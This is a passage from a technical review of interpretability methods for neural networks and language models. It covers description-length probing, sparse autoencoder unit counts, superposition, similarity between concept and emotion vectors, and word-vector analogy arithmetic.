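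A single unit could reach a perfect score for a cluster at the edge of the same data, but in one autoencoder, raising the score from 0.475 to 0.996 took three units. The cluster was equally easy to separate in both cases, so the higher count was due to which units the autoencoder happened to learn.

### Counting bits instead of neurons

Description length measures complexity more directly than the number of neurons does. Naming one of 4,096 neurons takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Naming ten takes about 98 bits, rather than 120, because their order doesn't matter. If each weight takes another 8 bits, describing the one-neuron detector takes 20 bits and describing the ten-neuron detector takes 178.

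An encoding that uses more neurons can take fewer bits to describe. The average of a layer's activations uses all 4,096 neurons, but its description is short, "weight every neuron equally". A detector with ten unrelated weights takes longer to describe.

A short detector is also no bargain if it makes many mistakes, because a full description of the labels has to correct them:

total = bits for the detector + bits for the labels, given the detector

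The table applies this to 10,000 examples, half of which contain the concept.

| Detector | Bits for the detector | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One neuron, 90% accurate | 20 | 4,690 | 4,710 |
| Ten neurons, 95% accurate | 178 | 2,864 | 3,042 |

The ten-neuron detector gives the shorter description here, but which detector counts as simplest depends on the amount of data. With only 100 examples, the total would be about 67 bits for the one-neuron detector and 207 for the ten-neuron detector.

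### Probing with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this idea into a way to test language models. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must use a probe to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

They have two ways of calculating how many bits it takes to send the labels. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values, so a weight that needs little precision takes few bits. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and the sender and receiver both train the same probe on them. They use that probe to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat. If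 a probe can learn the concept from a few examples, most of the labels take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, on tagging each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They compared this with Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a random but fixed tag. Nothing in the activations corresponds to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The table shows the length of the variational code in thousands of bits.

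| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Judging by accuracy alone, the model would seem to encode the random tags better than the real ones in layer 0. The code lengths correctly show the opposite in every layer. The code lengths also changed little with the probe's size or random seed, whereas accuracy in layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings.

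The variational method also removes parts of the probe that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the tags. For the real tags in layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35, while for the random tags they shrank only to 272 and 260.

For the real tags, the probe kept 406 of ELMo's own 1,024 coordinates in layer 0 and 664 in layer 1, although the code for layer 1 was only about half as long. The coordinate count and the code length therefore rank the two layers in opposite orders. The comparison is imperfect because the probe handles 45 tags at once and the method doesn't search for the smallest set of coordinates. Much of layer 0's code also corrects errors that no probe could avoid without context. Even so, an encoding can be easy to learn from and still involve most of a layer's coordinates.

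### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that description length also has a weakness, because it depends on a prior, the advance agreement about which weights are likely and so get short codes. For example, the figure of 12 bits per neuron assumes that all 4,096 neurons are equally likely to matter. If sender and receiver had agreed on a shortlist of 16, naming one would take only 4 bits.

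Pimentel and colleagues suggest reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead. They train many probes, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep the Pareto frontier, which is every probe that no other probe beats on both. The curves in earlier sections of accuracy against the number of neurons, k, are similar, with k as the measure of complexity.

Considering only accuracy or only simplicity gives absurd results. A language model's activations for a sentence generally contain as much information as the sentence itself, so a powerful enough probe could extract any grammatical property, and its accuracy would not show how the model encodes that property. If only simplicity matters, the best representation is a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate per word in the vocabulary and encodes only the word's identity. For labelling parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and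 Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText vectors, which also ignore context, gave higher accuracy than the language model BERT at every level of complexity.

This result is partly due to the task, since an easy task can make an encoding look simple by requiring little of it. In English, looking up each word's tag in a dictionary gives the right answer 86% of the time. On the harder task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, BERT scored 0.57 in English on a measure of the area under the frontier, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors.

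One-hot vectors also show that the complexity of an encoding depends on how complexity is measured. They did well when Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of a linear probe by the size and rank of its weight matrix. They would do very badly if complexity were measured by the number of neurons, because a noun detector would need a separate weight for every noun in the vocabulary.

### The count depends on the axes

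Rotating the axes loses no information, but it can greatly change how many of them a concept vector uses. If a concept vector uses all 4,096 neurons, we can rotate the axes until one of them points along the vector, and the count falls to 1.

Describing the rotated axis requires giving its weight on each of the 4,096 neurons, which takes about 33,000 bits at 8 bits per weight. Naming a neuron takes only 12 bits, because researchers have agreed in advance to use the neuron axes. The difference in length depends on that agreement, and those axes may have no special role in the network.

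The number of neurons is a better measure of an encoding's complexity in an MLP, just after the nonlinear function, than in the residual stream, where a single MLP neuron can change all 4,096 coordinates.

### Superposition, unions and conjunctions

Three neurons together may detect a concept well even when no single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not prove superposition, because there are at least two other explanations. The concept could be a union of narrower ones, as when a model detects athletes by combining separate neurons for different sports. It could also be a conjunction, as when a model has no neuron for living female footballers but combines one for living people, one for women and one for football.

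The probe's weights can't distinguish a union, a conjunction and a superposition. If each of three neurons has an activation of either 0 or 1, the probe could give each neuron a weight of 1 in all three cases. For a union, the threshold would be between 0 and 1, so that any one active neuron is enough. For a conjunction or superposition, it would be between 2 and 3, so that all three neurons must be active. To tell the three cases apart, we have to look at when the neurons are active.

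| Explanation | Neurons active when the concept is present | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Usually one | Little outside the concept |
| Conjunction | All | Things that share one part of the concept, such as living men |
| Superposition | All | Unrelated things |

Gurnee and colleagues propose checking which neurons are active together. If each athlete activates only one of the neurons, the concept is a union. This check doesn't distinguish conjunction from superposition, because all the neurons are active in both cases.

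Labels for the parts of a concept can help distinguish a conjunction from superposition. For the footballer example, a researcher could collect names for all eight combinations of living or dead, female or male, and footballer or not. In a conjunction, one neuron would respond to living people regardless of their sex or occupation, and the other neurons would each respond to one of the other properties. In superposition, the neurons would not match individual properties in this way, and each would respond to many unrelated things across a wide sample of text, as the neurons for "social security" did.

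Even a clear pattern can mislead if the examples are too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for different kinds of athlete, but these turned out to respond to anything related to the athlete's sport, including words that aren't names. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

The three explanations differ in what the number of neurons implies about complexity. In a conjunction, the number reflects the concept itself, which has three parts. In a union, it reflects how finely the network divides the subject. In superposition, it mostly reflects how crowded the layer is, so the same concept might need only one neuron in a wider network. Real cases can be mixtures, and the parts may lie in different layers, so a probe on a single layer would miss some of them.

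### Labels that don't match the network's categories

A label broader than the network's categories will look like a union of several of them, as "capital letters" seems to in larger Pythia models. When a label is narrower than the network's category, the probe needs extra neurons to rule out everything else in that category.

A unit's label can also be slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to see whether any unit matched the concept "starts with b" or its equivalent for another letter. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that was active on 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these units came close to matching their letter. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so its category was more like "has a b near the start".

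A probe for words that start with "b" would need more neurons to exclude "getBean". The higher count would measure how much the label differs from the nearest category in the model, which the model may encode simply.

### Encodings that linear probes miss

All these counts assume that a weighted sum of neurons can detect the concept. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of neurons A and B is active. If the four combinations of active and inactive are equally common, no linear probe can be right more than 75% of the time. Adding thousands of irrelevant neurons doesn't help, so the count would rise to the size of the whole layer without the probe succeeding, even though A and B contain all the information needed.

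Curved encodings cause a milder version of this problem. Pimentel and colleagues point to earlier evidence that BERT represents a word's position in the sentence along a spiral, which doesn't fit the linear encoding that linear probes assume. A more flexible probe could follow the spiral, but it could also learn more of the task itself instead of relying on what BERT encodes. This is another reason to report a probe's complexity along with its accuracy.

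### Counting units in a learned dictionary

Researchers who find neuron counts too dependent on the choice of axes often count the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, precisely defines such a count for the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The method ranks the units by how much more active they are on a concept, such as "horses", than on other objects. A linear probe then uses the top-ranked units to tell image patches that show the object from the background. The count is the smallest number of these units, up to 64, with which the probe reaches 95% of its accuracy with all the units.

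This definition is easy to apply, but its threshold can be too low. If a horse fills 8% of the picture, a probe that never detects it is still right for 92% of the patches. If the full probe were 96% accurate, the threshold would be 95% of that, or 91.2%, and the probe that never detects the horse would pass. Baker also argues that detection is only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether changing the chosen units adds the object to a picture or removes it.

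The count also depends on the type of autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts: ten kinds of object in photographs and the five levels of star rating in Yelp reviews. In some of their autoencoders, a unit is active whenever its own input is high enough, and 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several of these units. For tench, a kind of fish, five units raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768. In the others, called Top-K autoencoders, only a fixed number of units with the highest inputs can be active at once. Across both types, 12 of the 15 concepts scored best with a single Top-K unit. But whether that unit is active also depends on the other units' inputs, so a count of one understates how much computation is involved.

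Zhang and colleagues combine units only by requiring all of them to be active, which works for conjunctions but not for unions. If an autoencoder has separate units for different kinds of one-star review, few reviews activate all of them, so adding units makes the score worse. In very sparse autoencoders, scores usually fell as units were added. If only one of several units had to be active, those concepts might turn out to need more units and be detected better.

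### Sparsity and coverage

A third way is to count how many of the dictionary's directions are needed to rebuild a concept vector. Suppose the vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) alone accounts for 64% of the vector's squared length, and both together account for all of it. If the dictionary also contained (0.8, 0.6), one direction would be enough.

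Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use this approach to compare sparse autoencoders for vision models. They measure how well a few of an autoencoder's directions, combined with nonnegative weights, can rebuild concept vectors that a network learned from human labels. The autoencoders came closest to the human concepts at an intermediate level of sparsity.

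They also stress that small changes in an autoencoder's size, sparsity or training can produce a very different dictionary that reconstructs the activations about equally well. The number of units therefore depends partly on the dictionary, whereas a count of neurons at least uses the network's own axes.

A larger dictionary can describe a concept with fewer units, but each unit takes more bits to name. Naming ten units out of 131,072 takes about 148 bits, compared with 98 for ten of 4,096 neurons. The dictionary also has to be specified, and it contains about 537 million weights if the layer has 4,096 neurons, though every concept uses the same dictionary.

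A sparse autoencoder doesn't necessarily give each feature one unit either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as dividing a fixed number of units among features to minimise the total error. In this model, the number of units a feature gets depends on its geometry and how often it occurs, so two equally complex features can get different numbers of units just because one is more common.

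Sets of active units also reflect meaning only loosely. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared these sets for texts before and after controlled changes in meaning, and found that changes in the sets did not match changes in meaning as people see it.

### How well a few units work in practice

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the k units whose average activation differed most between the two classes. If these units encoded concepts simply, a small k should have been enough, and the probes should have done especially well with few training examples.

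Accuracy kept improving as the probes used more units, and the main experiments used 16 or 128. When the researchers added these probes to a set of standard methods and picked the most promising method for each task, average performance fell slightly. The probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. This is good evidence that these dictionaries rarely made concepts easier to detect. It is weaker evidence about how many units a concept needs, because the standard methods could use every coordinate of the activations, including information that the autoencoder had lost.

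Some single units detected a concept very well, but this didn't always mean that the model encoded the concept simply. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the unit wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Another unit distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

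## Whether similar concepts have nearby vectors

Concepts that people consider related usually have nearby vectors, in both image networks and language models. But which vectors are close depends partly on the fitting method. In the same layer, "dog" can be closest to "cat" with one method and to "muzzle" with another. In language models, two vectors can also be close mainly because both concepts are good or both are bad.

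### Comparing two tables of similarities

The basic test is to calculate the cosine between every pair of concept vectors and compare the results with a human measure of similarity. The quickest version is to read each concept's nearest neighbours and see whether they make sense. This is a lenient test, since people can find a connection between almost any two words. A stricter version calculates a rank correlation across all pairs (125,250 for 501 concepts) to measure how far the cosines and human scores agree on which pairs are most alike.

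Human measures of similarity don't all measure the same thing. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns by kind, so "dog" is near "cat" and far from "paw". Word embeddings such as word2vec give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "dog" can be near both "cat" and "paw". Researchers can also ask people to rate or compare similarities directly.

A cosine also has to be compared with the cosines expected by chance, which depend on the layer's width. Two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero in a layer of 256 neurons, and within about 0.016 in a layer of 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance in a language model with layers that wide, even though the vectors are 78 degrees apart.

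### Neighbours in an image network

Fong and Vedaldi listed the nearest neighbours of several concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The table shows the top three for each kind of vector. BRODEN has no pixel labels for scenes, so "bedroom" has only a classification vector.

| Concept | Segmentation vectors | Classification vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52) |
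| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62), balcony (0.56) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54), hovel (0.54) |
| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66), carriage (0.54) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53), bicycle (0.52) |
| Bedroom | – | headboard (0.90), bed (0.85), pillow (0.84) |

They conclude that segmentation vectors group objects of the same kind, while classification vectors group things that belong together, like an animal and its parts. The table mostly fits this, but the segmentation vector for "wheel" is closest to that for "bicycle", and the classification vector for "house" is close to those for two other kinds of house.

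The training examples probably explain the difference. The segmentation vector for "dog" is trained only on images that contain dogs. It has to separate dogs from the grass or sofa around them but rarely from cats, so it can use filters for fur and legs that also respond to cats. The classification vector has to separate images with dogs from all other images, including those with cats. Muzzles and paws tend to appear in the same images as dogs, so the classification vectors for all three have to pick out many of the same images.

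Classification vectors also reflect the setting in which objects appear. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors for 20 kinds of object, Fong and Vedaldi found cats and dogs (indoors) in one group, sheep, cows and horses (outdoors) in another, and birds and aeroplanes (the sky) in a third. The segmentation vectors instead formed one group of animals and one of vehicles.

So "dog" has two different nearest neighbours in the same layer of the same network, because a concept's neighbours depend on the task used to fit the vectors as well as on the network.

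### Comparing networks with WordNet and word2vec

Fong and Vedaldi then compared 24 sets of vectors for 501 concepts: a segmentation set and a classification set from each of 11 networks, one set from WordNet, and one from word2vec. Each WordNet vector has 1,664 entries, one per category, with a 1 for every category on the concept's path through the hierarchy and a 0 for the rest. If two concepts have ten categories each and share eight, the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0.8.

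The distance between two sets of vectors is the sum, over all pairs of concepts, of the squared difference between the two cosines:

D = Σ (cosine in set 1 − cosine in set 2)²

Classification vectors were closer to both WordNet and word2vec than segmentation vectors were. Colour concepts matched WordNet well. The classification vectors from two self-supervised networks, one trained on sound and one on tracking moving patches, differed most from the rest.

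The WordNet result is surprising because WordNet puts "dog" near "cat" and far from "muzzle", and the segmentation vectors come closer to doing the same. The distance measure may explain the result, since it depends on the overall level of the cosines as well as their order. Suppose three pairs of concepts have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 in WordNet. A network with cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has the pairs in the right order, but its distance is 0.27. A network in which all three cosines are 0.3 doesn't distinguish the pairs, yet its distance is lower, at 0.18. A rank correlation would give the first network a perfect score, so it would be a better way to judge which task produces more human-like similarities.

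### Neighbours among 1,036 concepts in language models

The concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues fitted to pairs of contrasting stories are also near the vectors for similar concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal, and 0.850 with care versus harm. Its median cosine similarity with all the other concepts is 0.163.

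The vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, which means they differ by about 19 degrees. Two vectors for the same concept, each fitted to half of its stories, typically differ by about 6 degrees, which suggests that the method did not just find the same vector twice. After correcting for the smaller samples, every concept in three models was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as sampling noise would explain.

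This shows only that the vectors are distinct for a given collection of stories, and the choice of writer affects them more than sampling noise does. Two language models wrote the stories. In Qwen3-8B, vectors for the same concept fitted to each writer's stories had a median cosine of 0.870, or an angle of about 30 degrees. Changing the writer therefore moves a typical vector by more than the angle between warmth and empathy. Related vectors may all move together, in which case warmth and empathy would still be distinct for each writer.

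A clustering algorithm also grouped concepts from different classes the researchers had defined. One group contained correct code and valid syntax together with conscientiousness and reliability. In the 15 groups they describe, the average cosine between members ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.07 for random groups of the same size. These groups are plausible, but the researchers don't compare the full table of cosines with human similarity judgements.

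Concepts with similar vectors in one model tend to have similar vectors in others. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the other 1,035 by the cosine similarity of their vectors to its own, then compared the rankings across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. Even one of the least consistent concepts, finding an exact closed-form solution, had a correlation of 0.868.

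However, all three models were given the same stories, so their agreement partly reflects the texts. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how language models and text embedding models represent individual English words, and found less agreement for rare words than for common ones. Rare concepts may therefore have less reliable neighbours.

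### Emotion vectors

Human ratings provide a more independent check for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used 205,200 short stories to extract vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text.

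In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, using new stories written by Claude. Near-synonyms had almost identical vectors. The cosine similarity was 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy".

Both studies applied principal component analysis to the emotion vectors. The first component is the direction along which the vectors differ most, and the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. In both models, the first component matched people's ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (valence), and the second matched ratings of how activating it is (arousal).

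| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of the variance | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Its correlation with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component's share of the variance | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Its correlation with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Ratings were available for only 45 of the emotions, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.72 could easily be chance. The evidence for arousal is also weaker than the table suggests. When Hollowell recalculated the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, the second one no longer matched arousal, so Hollowell doesn't count that axis as replicated. Hollowell's follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language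 Models* (2026) also finds that valence and arousal organise emotion representations.

These results concern how models represent emotion concepts. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that Sofroniew and colleagues don't present them as evidence that models feel emotions as humans do.

### Comparisons with human judgements

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) made perhaps the most direct comparison with people in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They analysed ratings of 360 words on 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from a survey of 1,750 Americans. If people who see a word as beautiful also tend to see it as soft, those two scales are correlated. For each scale, the researchers built a vector in Llama models by averaging the activation differences between ten pairs of antonyms, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible".

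The cosines between these vectors closely tracked the correlations between the scales in the survey. The vectors also varied along relatively few directions. The top three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with about 9% if all 32 vectors had been perpendicular.

The cosines also predicted side effects of steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline added the vector for one scale to the activations for a word, then asked the model to place the word on another scale. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two vectors. We would expect this if the model reads each quality along a direction, because moving the activations a distance a along one vector moves them a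 × cosine along the other.

For objects, the largest comparison uses an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. These choices cover only a fraction of the roughly one billion possible triples, so they fitted a 66-dimensional vector to each object to predict the choices. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models' vectors aligned strongly with the human ones, and many dimensions had clear meanings, such as "animal-related". But these vectors were fitted to the models' answers, not taken from their activations, so a model could give human-like answers even if the angles between its own concept vectors were quite different.

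Cosines between fixed vectors cannot match human similarity judgements perfectly. A cosine is the same in both directions and in every context, but *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites classic evidence that people's judgements can depend on the order of comparison and on the context. "Dog" goes with "cat" if the third item is a chair, but perhaps with "bone" if the third item is a saucer of milk. One remedy from psychology is to weight each dimension according to the context, so that the same vectors can produce different similarities.

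### Concepts that occur together

Two vectors can be close only because the researcher's examples of one concept often contain the other. Suppose a layer has one neuron for stripes and another for red, and each rises by 2 when its property is present. Half of the pictures are striped and half are red, but 80% of the red pictures are striped, compared with 20% of the others. The difference of means for red is then 2 on the red neuron and 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 on the stripe neuron. For stripes, it is 1.2 on the red neuron and 2 on the stripe neuron. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.88, although the network represents the two properties in perpendicular directions.

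Nicolson and colleagues examine this problem, which they call entanglement, in *Explaining Explainability* (2024). They visualise the associations between concepts and provide a synthetic dataset in which researchers can control which properties occur together. In the example, the cosine falls to 0 if red and non-red pictures are equally likely to be striped. A classifier would find the right vector for red even with the unbalanced pictures, because the red neuron alone separates them perfectly. But if that neuron were noisy, the classifier would also rely on stripes.

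Co-occurrence in the network's own training data can also make vectors similar. Prieto and colleagues' small models gave related directions to words that occur together because this helped reconstruct the text. This nearness is a real property of the network, so balancing the examples should not remove it.

One control for texts is to leave out the network's layers. Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, which assign each token a fixed vector regardless of context, so the emotion vectors depend only on which tokens the stories contain. They had much of the same neighbour structure as the vectors from the later layer, and their main axis had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, compared with 0.72 in the later layer. The correlation for arousal rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.67. Much of the nearness between emotions therefore comes from the words in the stories and their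 embeddings, while the layers contribute most of the arousal axis.

The embedding table also helps explain why emotion vectors are arranged similarly in different models. In the follow-up study, Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's emotion vectors to another's, using four-fifths of the emotions. For a typical remaining emotion, the map's output was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 170. Maps between vectors from the embedding tables were at least as accurate. The similarity between models is therefore weak evidence that their later layers compute the same thing.

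Hollowell also tested the vectors on text that Claude hadn't written for the study. Pairs of emotions with high cosines tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 between cosine and co-activation. The correlation was still 0.895 after subtracting each document's average, so the result doesn't depend on emotions sharing a document. But some of the agreement is automatic, because vectors with a cosine near 1 give nearly the same reading on almost any token.

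### A component that all vectors share

If every concept vector contains the same component, the cosine between any two of them rises. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part and a unique part of equal length, and the unique parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. Every pair of concepts then has a cosine of 0.5, even if the concepts are unrelated.

The usual way to control for an offset shared by all the vectors is to subtract their average. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the results to the same length consistently increased agreement between models. A shared offset can therefore make models look less similar than they are, as well as making concepts look more similar than they are.

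However, the average depends on which concepts are in the list. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that if most of the other emotions are negative, subtracting their average from "calm" leaves a vector that mainly means "positive". They avoid this by contrasting each concept with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious.

Contrasting a concept with a named opposite doesn't remove valence, because most of the pairs have a good side and a bad side. In each of the three models, one direction separating good from bad accounts for 23% to 25% of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors. In Llama, this direction has a cosine of 0.90 with the vector for earning versus breaking trust, and 0.87 with the vector for collaboration versus sabotage. It therefore contributes 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78 to the cosine between those two vectors, so they would look similar even if the concepts had nothing in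 common except being good.

People also judge many things as good or bad, so a model that does the same matches them in one respect. But a high correlation with human ratings could come almost entirely from this one distinction. Removing the good–bad direction from every vector and recalculating the neighbours would show how much finer similarity remains. The survey comparison gives a hint, since the first component was good–bad in both the models and the people, while the second and third matched less well individually. The three together still spanned similar spaces.

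### Which changes of coordinates preserve nearness

Rotating the axes doesn't change the cosine between any two vectors. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.14, 0.99). The cosine is still 0.8, but "dog" now uses two neurons instead of one. So we can't tell from the cosine whether a concept aligns with a single neuron. A cosine of 0.8 does mean that the two vectors can't both lie along axes, but this is true for any set of perpendicular axes, not just the neurons.

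*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) emphasises that stretching the axes changes cosines. This matters because some layers have no natural scale. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activations by an output vector for each token. If we divide the activations' second coordinate by 10 and multiply the output vectors' second coordinate by 10, the products and the model's output stay the same. But the concept vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98.

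Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed the "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that makes the vectors for concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates that puts activations and output vectors in one space without altering the model's predictions.

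This makes the choice explicit, but if the researcher chose the inner product to make the vectors for independent concepts perpendicular, finding that they are perpendicular can't count as a discovery. Yao and colleagues also cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that nearly perpendicular vectors are common in any space with many dimensions, and that whitening (rescaling the space so that it varies equally in all directions) can produce them by itself.

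Vectors elsewhere in a network can also be rescaled without changing its output. Inside an attention layer, stretching the query vectors can be offset by shrinking the key vectors to match, so cosines there are partly arbitrary. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, where researchers fitted the concept and emotion vectors. In a layer with ReLUs, a filter's activations can be multiplied by 10 if the next layer divides them by 10. This has little effect on Net2Vec's segmentation vectors, because they use only whether each filter's activation is in that filter's top 0.5%. Net2Vec's classification vectors use the activations themselves, so their cosines could change.

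Stretching also enlarges a neuron's entry in a difference of means but shrinks its weight in a classifier. The similarity of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" comes from readout vectors, and the 0.943 between warmth and empathy comes from differences of means, so warmth and empathy aren't necessarily the more similar pair.

A researcher can still treat the angles in a trained network as facts about that network. Yao and colleagues argue that any more general claim requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs. The agreement between Qwen, Llama and Gemma is partial evidence of this stability in the residual stream. If each model's space were stretched arbitrarily, the models' rankings of 1,035 neighbours would be unlikely to match so closely, even for the same stories.

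## Whether adding and subtracting concept vectors gives meaningful results

Adding and subtracting vectors gives meaningful results for some relations, mainly those that link each item to exactly one other, such as countries and their capitals. The famous tests on word vectors overstate how well this works because they exclude the input words as answers. In language models, the arithmetic becomes much more accurate once researchers filter out information irrelevant to the relation. The best-known example from an image network, grass + blue − green = sky, is weak evidence.

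### The analogy test

If "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen", the step from "man" to "king" might be the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". The four words would then be the corners of a parallelogram, and

king − man + woman = queen

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this model of human analogies in 1973. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found the same pattern in the word vectors of a small neural language model. They scaled the vectors to length 1, added and subtracted them, and took the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time. The model had a vocabulary of 82,000 words, so guessing would almost never succeed.

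Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, extended the test to 19,544 questions of 14 kinds, including capitals, currencies and family relations. Their skip-gram model, one of the two versions of word2vec, learns a word's vector by using it to predict the words nearby. It answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar correctly. A synonym of the expected answer counted as a mistake.

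### Why the arithmetic can work

Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself (w) and one for its role as context for other words (c). Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that if the model fits its training text perfectly, these vectors satisfy

w · c = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] − log k

The left side is the inner product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries. On the right, p(w, c) is how often the two words occur near each other, p(w) p(c) is how often they would do so by chance, and k is a constant that the researcher sets before training.

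When we subtract one word from another, k and p(c) cancel:

(king − man) · c = log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)]

Here p(c | king) is the probability that a word near "king" is c. Suppose that among 10,000 words near each of the four words, "throne" and "he" occur this often:

| Context word | Near "man" | Near "king" | Near "woman" | Near "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
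| he | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

Going from "man" to "king" multiplies the frequency of "throne" by 50 and doesn't change the frequency of "he". Going from "woman" to "queen" does the same. If the ratios match for every context word, then king − man and queen − woman have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the two differences are equal, so king − man + woman is exactly the vector for "queen".

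The developers of GloVe, another method for learning word vectors, conjectured this condition in 2014. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for skip-gram. They point out that an earlier theory by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues assumed that word vectors are spread evenly across all directions, which experiments contradict.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that is easier to check. If the same step links every pair of words, all the steps have the same length. In their theory, the length of the step between words x and y depends only on

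log [p(x | y) p(y | x)]

so this quantity should be the same for every pair in an analogy. Across the 14 kinds of question, accuracy was lower where it varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. The table shows some of their results, with the input words excluded from the answers.

| Relation | Example | Times a typical pair occurs together in Wikipedia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
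| Capitals of well-known countries | Athens, Greece | 3,436 | 95.4% |
| Family | brother, sister | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Past tense | walking, walked | 444 | 65.1% |
| Comparatives | great, greater | 194 | 87.2% |
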